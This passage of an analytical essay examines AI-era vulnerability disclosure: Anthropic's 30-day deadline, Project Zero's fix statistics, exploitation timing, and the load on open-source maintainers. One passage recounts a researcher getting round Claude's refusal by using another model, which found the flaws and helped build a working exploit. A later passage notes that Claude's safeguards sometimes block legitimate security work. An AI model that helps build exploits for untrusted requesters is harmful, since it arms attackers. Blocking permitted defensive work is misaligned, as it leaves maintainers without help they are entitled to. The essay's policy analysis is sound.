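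The balance also depends on how updates reach users. In the image library example, the full details are withheld from day 40 to day 70, and phone owners have no update to install for the first 25 of those days. Publishing the details then would help attackers and do almost nothing for the owners, who can learn from a short notice that they should switch off image previews. If a program updates itself overnight, withholding the details for 30 days protects only the few users who haven't received the update.

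### How soon do attacks follow?

Published figures on how soon attackers exploit a flaw measure different things. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, averages the time from a patch to the first known attack, counting the time as negative if the attack came before the patch. The report with Mandiant's latest figure draws on the company's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025.

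The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Edgescan tests its clients' systems and measures how long serious flaws in them take to fix. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) presents Edgescan's results alongside Mandiant's.

| Measurement | Earlier figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
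| Mandiant: average time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7: median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Rapid7: mean time from publication to CISA's list | 61 days | 28.5 days |
| Rapid7: share of published flaws with confirmed attacks | under 0.1% (2022) | 0.8% |
| Edgescan: average time to fix a serious flaw | about the same | about 48 to 76 days |

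Mandiant's figure, the one quoted most often, is an average, and an average can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is −7 days. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* nevertheless takes the figure to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists, and Madhavapeddy reads it the same way. xm4ch1ne describes it as if it were a median.

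Mandiant's figure is also a poor guide to how much attackers learn from patches, because those who strike before a patch exists cannot have learned about the flaw from it. AI also explains little of the fall since 2018. According to xm4ch1ne, the average had already dropped to 32 days in 2021–22 and to five in 2023, before language models were much use for building attacks.

One case in Mandiant's report is more relevant to this question. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before there was a patch, and three more attacked it after patches came out in late July. The later groups may have learned from the patches or from the publicity around the first attacks, but we can't tell which from these numbers.

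Rapid7's figures give Silvanovich some support. Half of the exploited flaws reached CISA's list within five days of publication, long before a 30-day wait would have ended. The attacks must have started even earlier, since CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of them. Because the figures depend on when CISA lists a flaw, part of the apparent acceleration could be CISA working faster. Madhavapeddy mentions marimo, a programming tool, where the first attempted attack came nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published a demonstration. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. He was looking for fast cases, so these two show how quickly attackers can act rather than what is typical.

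But Rapid7 also found that attackers are known to have used only 0.8% of the flaws published in 2025. It counted 146 newly published flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed attacks, up from 71 the year before. Some attacks go unnoticed, but even if the true share were five times as high, attackers would have left 96% of the published flaws alone. So although a vendor planning for the worst can sensibly assume that attacks will start the day a patch is released, this doesn't happen with most flaws. That could change quickly, since all of these figures predate the AI models of 2026.

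Users are much slower than the fastest attackers. If serious flaws take 48 days or more to fix on average, many systems are still vulnerable when Anthropic's 30-day wait ends, and the old 45-day wait was also too short for them. But Edgescan's figure is only a rough guide to how fast people install patches, because it includes flaws in companies' own websites, where someone has to write the fix first.

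### Is a rumour enough?

Madhavapeddy's larger claim is that attackers may not need the patch at all. Before he examined the proposed fix for cohttp, he asked Claude Fable to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths, but it refused because of its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, accepted the request and found several related flaws, and his AI agent produced a working attack on a test server in under a minute. He concluded that a question on a mailing list, or an odd change in a neglected part of a project, could now be enough to lead an attacker to a flaw.

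His test was easier than a real attacker's task, because he knew which code was affected and what kind of mistake to look for. A real attacker might have heard only that something is wrong with a library of 200,000 lines. Still, the test shows that one company's safeguards won't keep attackers from finding a flaw if another company's model will help find it.

Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given each flaw's public description, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. The test is small and the model is old, but the large difference shows that short descriptions greatly helped a model that could exploit flaws but rarely find them. Current models are far better at finding flaws by themselves, so a description probably helps them less, and withholding it probably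 protects less too.

The attacks on PHP in October 2026 are the most serious example of a failed embargo. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had each used AI models to find the same two critical flaws. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced, Wiz reported them on August 24, and PHP's developers acknowledged the reports on September 21. They planned to release the patch on October 22, but somebody who apparently didn't know about the embargo posted the flaws' CVE numbers on a public forum, and the developers released it a day early. Silcock, who says he is no security expert, reports that attackers were already using the flaws when the patch came out.

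The attack came within a day of the rumour, but attackers also had other clues available. The PHP Foundation said that Calif had leaked a video of the attack and that another company, Chainguard, had published fixes six hours early. Nobody has established which of these clues the attackers used, or whether they needed any of them.

Madhavapeddy proposes getting fixes to users faster, a point that InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also stresses in summarizing his argument. He points to Google's Chrome browser, which sends small updates straight to users. OCaml's maintainers can't do this because they don't control the computers that run their code. They can shorten the week or two between posting a fix and releasing it, but he warns that making a fix that breaks nothing else takes real work.

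The developers of the operating system OpenBSD have gone further in this direction. Bluhm (2026) writes in *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process* that they can release a fix within hours of a report. When another project has imposed an embargo, they prepare the patches and the web page privately and publish the code change only on the day of release. Attackers then get no head start from a public fix, but nobody outside the team can review or test it beforehand, which Bluhm lists as a drawback of embargoes. Madhavapeddy had posted his fix early because he wanted more people to look at it.

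Faster releases also help only users who install them, and some security specialists advise waiting before installing. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new release of a popular package, and someone usually notices within days. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, discusses an estimate that a "cooldown" before installing new releases reduces exposure to such attacks by 80–90%. But someone who applies a one-week cooldown to a security patch gives attackers a week to study it. Users could exempt security fixes, but their software would have to recognise them, and a fix whose CVE number is a month late may look like any other update.

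### Do known flaws matter more than secret ones?

Most of this dispute concerns flaws that few people know about, but attackers also use AI to exploit known ones. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations deal with attacks, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, which makes them faster, cheaper and more thorough. They are also easy to notice, and the NCSC thinks standard precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it has seen.

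On this evidence, a typical organisation would gain more from dealing with known weaknesses than from any change in how long Anthropic keeps a new one secret. Disclosure deadlines don't apply to some of those known weaknesses, and vendors can't patch them. The NCSC's examples include a forgotten key, which is a password-like code that someone left where attackers could find it.

Patches for new flaws have not yet led to a matching rise in attacks either. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. That was on November 3, three weeks before the NCSC reported its marked rise. Both statements can be true if attackers have mostly used AI to target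 old weaknesses and have not kept up with the new patches.

But the NCSC can only count attacks that it or the victims notice. Noisy attacks on known flaws are the easiest to spot, and a spy agency with a secret flaw would take more care to avoid detection. Mandiant, which investigates targeted attacks, sees many more flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. So a ministry or a telephone company has more reason to worry about secret flaws than a chain of shops does.

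People can also know about a flaw without being able to exploit it. PHP's developers had known about one of their two flaws since an audit in 2024. According to Silcock, they put it aside because they had more pressing concerns and couldn't agree on a fix, and because nobody could work out how to exploit it. Two years later, people using AI models worked out how. Projects have probably set aside many other flaws because nobody could exploit them, and those now need another look.

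An NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 judged that AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems without the latest fixes. On December 1, the agency warned of a further increase in the threat after two AI models broke through the hardest practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Edgescan's averages suggest that many organisations still take weeks to install them.

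## Does a shorter deadline get flaws fixed sooner?

Cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 helps users mainly if it speeds up the patch. If maintainers keep to their old pace, attackers may get the details weeks before a patch exists. Anthropic points out that models can now help write fixes, but it gives no evidence that a shorter deadline makes anyone release fixes faster.

### Why vendors may patch too late

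*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the standard economic argument for a deadline. In its model, a body that acts in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, decides how long a flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the losses its users suffer, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society.

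Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw costs a company's customers $100,000 a day in expected losses and costs the company $20,000 a day in lost business. Finishing the patch a day sooner would cost $50,000 in overtime. Society would gain from the overtime, but the company would lose $30,000 on it, so it waits. Now suppose that a finder will publish the flaw on day 30, raising the customers' losses to $1 million a day and the company's to $200,000. Each day of delay after day 30 would cost the company more than the overtime, so it pays for the overtime. If it finishes in time, nobody suffers the higher losses.

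The best policy in the model is therefore to shorten the period of secrecy enough to make the vendor work faster. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day the secrecy ends. But the vendor has to believe that the flaw will be published on time, and Anthropic has left some serious flaws unpublished after their deadlines. The vendor also has to be able to meet the deadline. If the company in the example needs 60 days however much it spends, a 30-day deadline only makes the higher losses start sooner.

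Arora, Telang and Xu also found that more time doesn't always lead to better patches. In another version of their model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. This makes publication less harmful to them and allows a shorter deadline, but it can also raise the total harm, because users who can't protect themselves are still exposed.

The model doesn't fit Anthropic perfectly. A public body could in principle weigh the vendor's costs against users' losses for each flaw, but Anthropic sets the same two periods for every project and doesn't know in advance what a fix will cost. Volunteers who give software away also have no sales to lose.

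### What happened after publication

The main statistical study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It uses records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq list, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. For example, a 1% daily chance while the flaw was secret would rise to almost 2.5% once it was public, cutting the average wait for a patch from 100 days to about 40.

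Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects were faster than companies with closed code. Vendors were slower when someone other than CERT/CC had published the flaw, which suggests that they considered who was pressuring them.

This is good evidence that vendors respond to publication, but less direct evidence about deadlines. The study measured what vendors did after a flaw became public, whereas a deadline is supposed to make them act before then. It did not compare a 30-day deadline with a 90-day one. Publication also wasn't random, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. The data come from the early 2000s, when vendors received far fewer reports than they do now.

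### Project Zero's fix times

Schoen (2022) examined 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021 under its 90-day deadline. Vendors had fixed 351 of them and refused to fix 14. Of the 11 still open, 8 were past the deadline. The table covers 346 of the fixed flaws.

| Vendor or project | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
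| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Adobe | 19 | 79% | 65 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 90% | 46 |
| Samsung | 10 | 80% | 72 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |
| All others | 55 | 87% | 44 |
| Total | 346 | 85% | 61 |

Only Linux averaged less than 30 days. Some of the other vendors' fixes must have been that fast too, but most of these organisations would have had to change how they work to meet a 30-day deadline regularly.

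The overall average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Much of this improvement may not be real. About two thirds of it came from the smaller vendors, and Schoen warned that their average may have fallen only because Project Zero was studying different products. If Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had each kept their 2019 share of the reports, their combined average would have fallen less, from 68 days to 62.

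The share of fixes that arrive within 90 days has hardly changed. Google put it at 85% in February 2015, when Project Zero was less than a year old and vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws it had found. By then Adobe had fixed all 37 flaws reported in its Flash player, which Google thought had more users and more versions to build than anything else the team had studied. So either the deadline had most of its effect within months, or many vendors would have met it anyway. Nobody has published comparable figures from before 2014 that could show which is true.

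Project Zero credits its deadline with larger changes at two companies it doesn't name. One became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and the other began releasing security updates twice as often. But Project Zero chose these examples itself, and a company can improve a lot in seven years for other reasons.

Project Zero's 2020 trial of its "full 90" rule is a rough test of its new policy, because both set a fixed publication date. Google's average time to fix a flaw fell from 49 days to 22 that year, then rose to 53 in 2021, after the trial. We would expect this pattern if a fixed date rewards early patches. However, the 2020 average covers only 13 Google flaws, and Microsoft got slightly slower that year.

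### Writing the fix or releasing it?

For most products, Schoen could not tell which part of the work took the time. Open-source browsers were an exception, because anyone can see when a fix enters the code.

| Browser | Flaws | Report to public fix | Public fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| Firefox | 8 | 17 days | 21 days | 38 days |
| WebKit (Apple) | 27 | 12 days | 61 days | 73 days |
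| All three | 75 | 9 days | 37 days | 46 days |

Writing the fix took only nine of the 46 days. Even if a model had written every patch instantly, the average would still have been 37 days, more than Anthropic now allows for a serious flaw. Models may also speed up testing, which accounts for part of the time before release, but they can't do much about a company's release schedule. A shorter deadline could help with that, since a company can decide to release more often. More frequent releases would also shorten the period in which attackers can read a fix that users can't yet install.

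Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slow because it releases most of its patches once a month, on the second Tuesday. Suppose Project Zero reports a flaw to Microsoft on February 1, 2028, under its future 30-day deadline. It would publish the details on March 2. Microsoft's next regular release days are February 8 and March 14, so it must finish the patch in a week, make a special release, or leave users exposed for 12 days. Anthropic could avoid this problem by granting a 14-day extension, but Project Zero is abolishing its grace period.

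Ordinary updates are also growing. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft's July 2026 update dealt with 622 flaws, three times the record of 206 set a month earlier. More frequent releases would make each update smaller, but Microsoft would have to test updates more often and its customers would have to install them more often.

### How many teams have to hurry?

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a finder reports 100 flaws to 100 teams, and each fix takes 60 days at the team's usual pace. Under a 90-day deadline, every team finishes before publication. If the finder cuts the deadline to 30 days, some teams hurry and finish on day 30, while the others still finish on day 60, after publication.

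Let s be the risk of an attack on each day that an unpatched flaw is secret, and q the higher risk on each day that it is public. A team that hurries saves its users 30 days at risk s. A team that doesn't hurry leaves its users with 30 days at risk q instead of s. If h is the share of teams that hurry, the shorter deadline reduces harm when

h × s > (1 − h) × (q − s), which simplifies to h > 1 − s/q.

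More than 90% of the teams must hurry if publication makes a flaw ten times as dangerous, and more than 50% if it makes the flaw only twice as dangerous. The next table uses an assumed s of 0.1% a day, at which the old deadline leads to six attacks on the 100 flaws.

| Teams that hurry | Attacks if q is twice s | Attacks if q is ten times s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 70% | 4.8 | 12.0 |
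| 90% | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Even if a deadline makes a team work somewhat faster, its users may face more risk. If publication makes the flaw ten times as dangerous and the team cuts its time from 60 days to 45, users spend 30 days at a risk of 0.1% a day, then 15 days after publication at 1% a day. Their total risk rises from 6% to 18%.

However, the example assumes that publication doesn't make the slow teams any faster, which conflicts with what Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found. Their result roughly implies that a team with 30 days of work left would finish in 12 once the flaw is public. In that case, the share of teams that must hurry for the shorter deadline to reduce harm falls from 90% to 75%. If publication also only doubles the danger, the shorter deadline reduces harm even when every team misses it.

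Rediscovery strengthens the case for a short deadline. When more people find the flaw independently, s rises, so each secret day carries more risk and publication adds less. If s rises from 0.1% to 0.3% while q stays at 1%, the share that must hurry falls from 90% to 70%. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a vendor reveals a flaw by releasing an update and users decide whether to install it. In that model, revealing the flaw can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort.

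But AI also makes it easier to build an attack from a published report, which raises q. CyberScoop reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers now exploit flaws much sooner after publication than the earlier average of 120 days. If s and q both triple, the share of teams that must hurry stays at 90%, and a mistake in either direction does three times as much harm. Anthropic's argument about rediscovery covers only s. To justify a shorter deadline this way, Anthropic would also need to show that s has risen faster than q, or that enough teams will hurry.

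Nobody has measured how much publication adds to the danger. Project Zero says that opportunistic attackers have reused flaws it published at the deadline about as often as flaws it published after a patch. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't give a value for q/s because it includes no flaws that stayed secret. The data also come from a period when turning a report into an attack took considerable skill.

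### Faulty patches and very slow fixes

In the example, every hurried patch works, but Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Users who install such a patch may think they are safe when they aren't, and attackers can study it to find what the vendor missed.

Project Zero's rules have given vendors a reason to patch carefully. Since 2020, according to Willis, the team has added the details of an incomplete fix to its original report and set no new deadline. If that report is already public, the details of the remaining hole become public too. This punishes careless work, but it also exposes users of a vendor that made an honest mistake under pressure. A 30-day deadline would leave less time for a second person to check the patch, unless the vendor releases the first version early or has a model test it.

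The example also treats every flaw as taking 60 days to fix. The shorter deadline doesn't affect a flaw that takes 20 days to fix. A flaw that takes 150 days would be public and unpatched for 60 days under the old deadline and 120 under the new one, if the team doesn't speed up. A few very slow fixes could therefore cancel out the gains from speeding up many others, which is a reason to treat hard cases separately, as Anthropic says it will.

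Finally, the example assumes that users are safe as soon as the patch is out. This makes hurrying look more useful than it is, since somebody who installs a day-30 patch on day 80 is unprotected until then. The example also assumes that publication doesn't help users, but some can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, so publication is less harmful than the example suggests.

### Three objections from vendors

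Before changing its policy, Project Zero asked for comments from the vendors that receive most of its reports. Silvanovich describes three concerns.

The vendors worried most that an immediate change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while they were still improving their processes. In the example, few teams can hurry at first, but more could after a year of preparation. Silvanovich partly agreed, saying that secrecy is losing its value but still has some short-term benefits.

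The vendors also feared that strict deadlines would lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones. Project Zero had already heard of vendors that put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Flaws that a company finds in its own product may be delayed the longest, because no outsider will publish them if the company waits. Project Zero argues that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank flaws by overall impact and hire enough people to fix all the important ones. This would work for a company that can afford more staff. If every report were due in 30 days, a company with too few staff would still have to choose which flaws to fix late.

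This concern also applies to Project Zero's own statistics. Schoen acknowledged that vendors may act faster on its reports than on others because they trust the team and know that it will publish. Some of the fixes in his table may therefore have been faster because vendors delayed work on flaws that aren't in it. A study that looked only at flaws with a deadline could find that deadlines work even if the average fix time across all flaws hadn't changed.

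The third concern was that vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. A 30-day deadline puts the most pressure on teams that can just about meet it. Oracle fixed only three of its seven flaws within 90 days, and the other four took more than 104 days. Seven flaws are too few to judge Oracle by, but a company with that record could reasonably decide that it can't fix flaws in 30 days and spend its effort elsewhere.

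A vendor that misses the 30-day deadline is still under some pressure, though. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors worked faster once a flaw was public, so the vendor has a reason to finish by day 40 instead of day 60. That pressure may be weaker if missed deadlines are common. If finders publish hundreds of unpatched flaws every month, customers and journalists may give little attention to any one.

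### Gradual or immediate?

Project Zero responded to these concerns by phasing in the change. It gave vendors 81 days' notice of the 60-day deadline and nearly 14 months' notice of the 30-day one. Silvanovich called the schedule "challenging but realistic". Anthropic moved to 30 days for serious flaws in a single step, with 46 days' notice. It did not mention consulting vendors or maintainers in its announcement.

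| | Project Zero | Anthropic (serious flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | November 13, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Intermediate step | 60 days from February 2, 2027 | None |
| 30-day deadline starts | January 3, 2028 | January 1, 2027 |
| First 30-day deadline expires | February 2, 2028 | January 31, 2027 |

The argument for shortening the deadline at once rather than gradually is that attackers won't wait for vendors to prepare. Gradual plans can also stall, as Project Zero's did after 2021, though this time Project Zero has set the dates in advance.

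The two organisations also report to different people. Project Zero reports mainly to large companies, whose release schedules involve many departments and take time to change. Its *Reporting Transparency* lists several flaws that it reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, all due on January 28. Anthropic's public record consists of open-source projects, which have historically fixed flaws faster. Linux was the only project in Schoen's table with an average under 30 days, and a small library can often release a new version as soon as the fix is ready. Such a project has fewer release procedures to change, so a year's notice would help it less.

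But Linux is an unusually well-staffed project, and Anthropic's record gives little reason to expect that most other projects will hurry. Maintainers had patched at most 31% of the May reports by about the 90-day deadline, far below the 90% or even the 75% in the example. However, Anthropic rarely enforced that deadline.

A trial would have given better evidence. Anthropic could have assigned 60-day deadlines to half of its serious reports for a few months and 30-day deadlines to the rest, then compared how long the patches took and how often they were faulty. Project Zero's phased plan allows a weaker comparison, between flaws reported before and after each step. Project Zero's first 60-day deadlines expire on April 3, 2027, two months after Anthropic's first 30-day deadlines.

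## Can maintainers keep up?

Maintainers who want to meet a 30-day deadline need time to do the work, and Anthropic is one of many finders now sending reports. By late May, Anthropic had reported flaws to 281 open-source projects. By November 2 it had reported flaws to 680, with an average of about seven reports each. Anthropic concedes that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and it offers them suggested patches, free tools and a pace agreed with them.

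### Thirty days of work

Suppose Anthropic reports the missing size check to the image library's three volunteers on January 4, 2027. They first reproduce the crash by opening Claude's test image. Then they judge how serious the flaw is, work out which released versions contain it, and write a fix. They test the fix, adapt it to each older version they still support, write an advisory, and warn the phone maker and the Linux distributors. They have until February 3 to do all this in their spare time.

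AI has sped up the first step, assessing a report, the most. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who considers a report with a working attack "basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer can verify it right away. Models can also search a project's history for the change that introduced the flaw, so maintainers know which versions to fix.

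Judging how serious a flaw is is harder to automate. The same missing check can be critical in a program that opens pictures from strangers but harmless in one that opens only its own files, so maintainers have to know how people use their code. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project promises to protect against.

Claude can draft the fix too. Ben Asher and colleagues had it check its drafts with "task verifiers", tools that try to trigger the original bug again and then run the project's own tests. They could not guarantee that passing patches are good enough to use, and advised maintainers to review them as strictly as patches from any other outsider.

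Keeping a security fix secret slows down its testing. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program, used to publish security fixes no earlier than 48 hours before the release. That was enough time for the automated tests, but it gave other developers little chance to notice problems. In *Pre-notification dilemmas* (2023), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gave this as one reason several fixes had been defective, including some that did not solve the reported problem.

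Linux kernel developers avoid this difficulty with AI-found bugs by fixing them in public from the start. According to Rudra, many public fixes go through automated tests and an automated reviewer called Sashiko before merging, while privately submitted fixes skip both.

AI also can't make other organisations ship the fix. By 2023, Stenberg had warned Linux distributors in advance about almost 130 curl flaws, but each distributor still had to prepare its own update. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has sped up its stable updates to a two-week cycle because of AI-found bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). A fix that just misses one of those updates could still take nearly two weeks to reach Ubuntu users, which is almost half of Anthropic's 30-day post-patch wait.

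### From junk reports to real bugs

In 2025, maintainers complained mostly about "AI slop", long reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg stopped paying for curl reports because the money attracted people who sent slop. Then the reports got better. *On curl and Mythos* (anderegg.ca, 2026) says nearly all of them were legitimate by May, but they arrived as fast as the slop had. *Your Critical Dependency Is Allowed to Sleep*, a June 2026 blog post, puts the volume at "reportedly" four to five times the 2024 rate but doesn't name a source.

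Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who can often dismiss an invented flaw quickly but have to fix a real one, and perhaps publish an advisory and a new release. In Shopifreaks' *cURL creator Daniel Stenberg calls Anthropic's Mythos AI bug-hunting tool*, Stenberg estimates that AI tools prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, which works out to at least 20 a month.

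Claude Opus 4.6 found its first flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. By the time three Anthropic researchers had checked and reported it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A researcher at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged them to send everything in bulk, even if they weren't sure a crash affected security. Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic sent 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those high-severity. According to a chart Anthropic published, 22 was more than Firefox had received from all sources in any month of 2025.

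Mozilla fixed most of the 112 issues in Firefox 148 and left the rest for later releases. This is encouraging, but Mozilla has paid staff and had agreed to receive reports in bulk. Ben Asher and colleagues also had Claude try to turn the reported flaws into attacks. It succeeded with only two, after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000, and in a test environment without some of the browser's protections. So in March, Mozilla's engineers usually had to judge a flaw from a crash, without a working attack. Newer models build attacks more easily, which gives maintainers better evidence but also helps attackers.

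The Linux kernel has had the largest increase. Developers fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers per release through much of the 6.x series, more than 1,000 in Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The kernel's developers give CVE numbers to many minor bugs, so the danger has not necessarily tripled, but minor bugs take time too. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, wrote "We are completely overwhelmed" and estimated that a third to a half of 648 patches in one cycle were low-priority work prompted by AI.

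In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, stopped reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated work had grown from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) also reports that the lead developer of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs safely, told Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought this might be the start of a turnaround, though most other areas hadn't reached that point. If he is right, the load is partly a backlog of old bugs that developers can work through, and the 30-day deadline will be easier to meet in a few years than in January 2027.

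### Projects that limit reports

Some projects have cut the number of reports they handle. Curl's developers decided not to process any security reports in July 2026, and members of a privacy forum debated the decision in *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026). Under Anthropic's new rules, a serious flaw reported on July 1 would have gone to an external coordinator on July 16 and become public on July 31, before the developers resumed processing reports. Under the old deadline, they would have had until September 29. Anthropic grants its 14-day extension only to maintainers who are making progress, so developers taking a month off wouldn't qualify.

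The Linux kernel's private security list now accepts only urgent, easily exploited bugs that threaten many users (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Every report must name the exact affected versions and include a way to trigger the bug. First-time reporters must send one report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more. They should also answer questions within seven days, or the kernel's developers will probably drop the report. A finder with thousands of open reports would need many people, or a reliable model, to meet the seven-day deadline.

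Other maintainers object to doing urgent unpaid work for companies that use their code. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the XML library libxml2, decided to treat security flaws as ordinary bugs. He called most of the secrecy around these flaws "just theater" and complained that big technology companies were pressuring volunteers to work for free.

Few maintainers seem to have commented publicly on the 30-day deadline. Stenberg wrote about Anthropic's reports two days after the announcement without mentioning the deadline. Arapov praised the quality of the reports, but he did so before the change. Judging by their rules for AI-found bugs, the kernel's developers would hardly object to 30 days. Kicinski and Stoakes complain about volume, which a 90-day deadline wouldn't reduce. But an overloaded team can recover from a busy month much more easily with 90 days than with 30.

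### Do Anthropic's patches and free tools help?

The patches that Anthropic suggests with its reports have had mixed results. Mozilla's engineers said that these patches, along with small test cases and detailed demonstrations, made them trust Claude's reports, but they still wrote their own fixes. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that some of Claude's patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. A rough patch can still save time by pointing to the faulty line.

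In its announcement, Anthropic also invites eligible maintainers and contributors to apply for six months of free Claude Ultra. A volunteer could use it to shorten reports, adapt a fix to older versions or draft an advisory. But the 30-day deadline will still apply after the free subscription ends. Claude may also repeat its original mistakes when checking its own reports.

Claude's safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work, as Madhavapeddy found with the OCaml web library. Security professionals, including maintainers, can apply to the Cyber Verification Program to have the safeguards adjusted. Applying before a report arrives would be sensible, since any wait for approval would use up part of the 30 days.

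Anthropic has also put $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund. TNW (2026) reports that the fund's grants will pay for patching widely used projects, automating scans and fixes, and designing software in ways that rule out whole types of attack. According to SecurityWeek, the credits go to organisations that help maintainers. Credits can pay for Claude to write patches, but not for the time volunteers take off work to review them.

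The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants more support for existing groups such as the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. It also argues that AI companies should publish data on their security experiments with open-source projects and show restraint.

### OSS Scanner

OSS Scanner is the largest of Anthropic's offers and leaves maintainers with the most checking. A core maintainer applies with a contact address and a file of instructions for building the project. If Anthropic accepts, its models search the code on Anthropic's computers, without internet access, and other AI agents check the results. The maintainers then get a bundle of reports by email, each with a way to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, a patch. Later scans look for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can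 pause the reports or leave.

Curl joined at the end of October. On November 5, its developers received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg turned the 45 into separate public reports over several days to soften the impact on his team. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were "just bugs", three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The patch proposed in that last report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Curl's developers noticed the error, but a tired volunteer working to a deadline might have missed it.

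Anthropic had measured the scanner's accuracy on more serious findings. Penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking systems with permission, examined 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version and judged 85 fit to report. Another 11 were real but duplicated other reports or findings, and one was invalid. *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* (2026), published by KIberblick, a German website about AI, adds figures from wolfSSL's maintainers and notes that Anthropic expects more than 90% of the scanner's reports to be correct.

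| Reports | Total | Real bugs | New vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sample (high and critical) | 97 | 96 | 85 judged fit to report |
| wolfSSL | 74 | 72 | 5 received CVE numbers |
| curl (medium and low) | 45 | 41 | 5 confirmed by the developers |

Curl's 91% meets Anthropic's expectation if "correct" means that there is a real bug, but the figure is 11% if it means that there is a vulnerability. The lower figure is partly due to curl's developers, who have recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of curl's other vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

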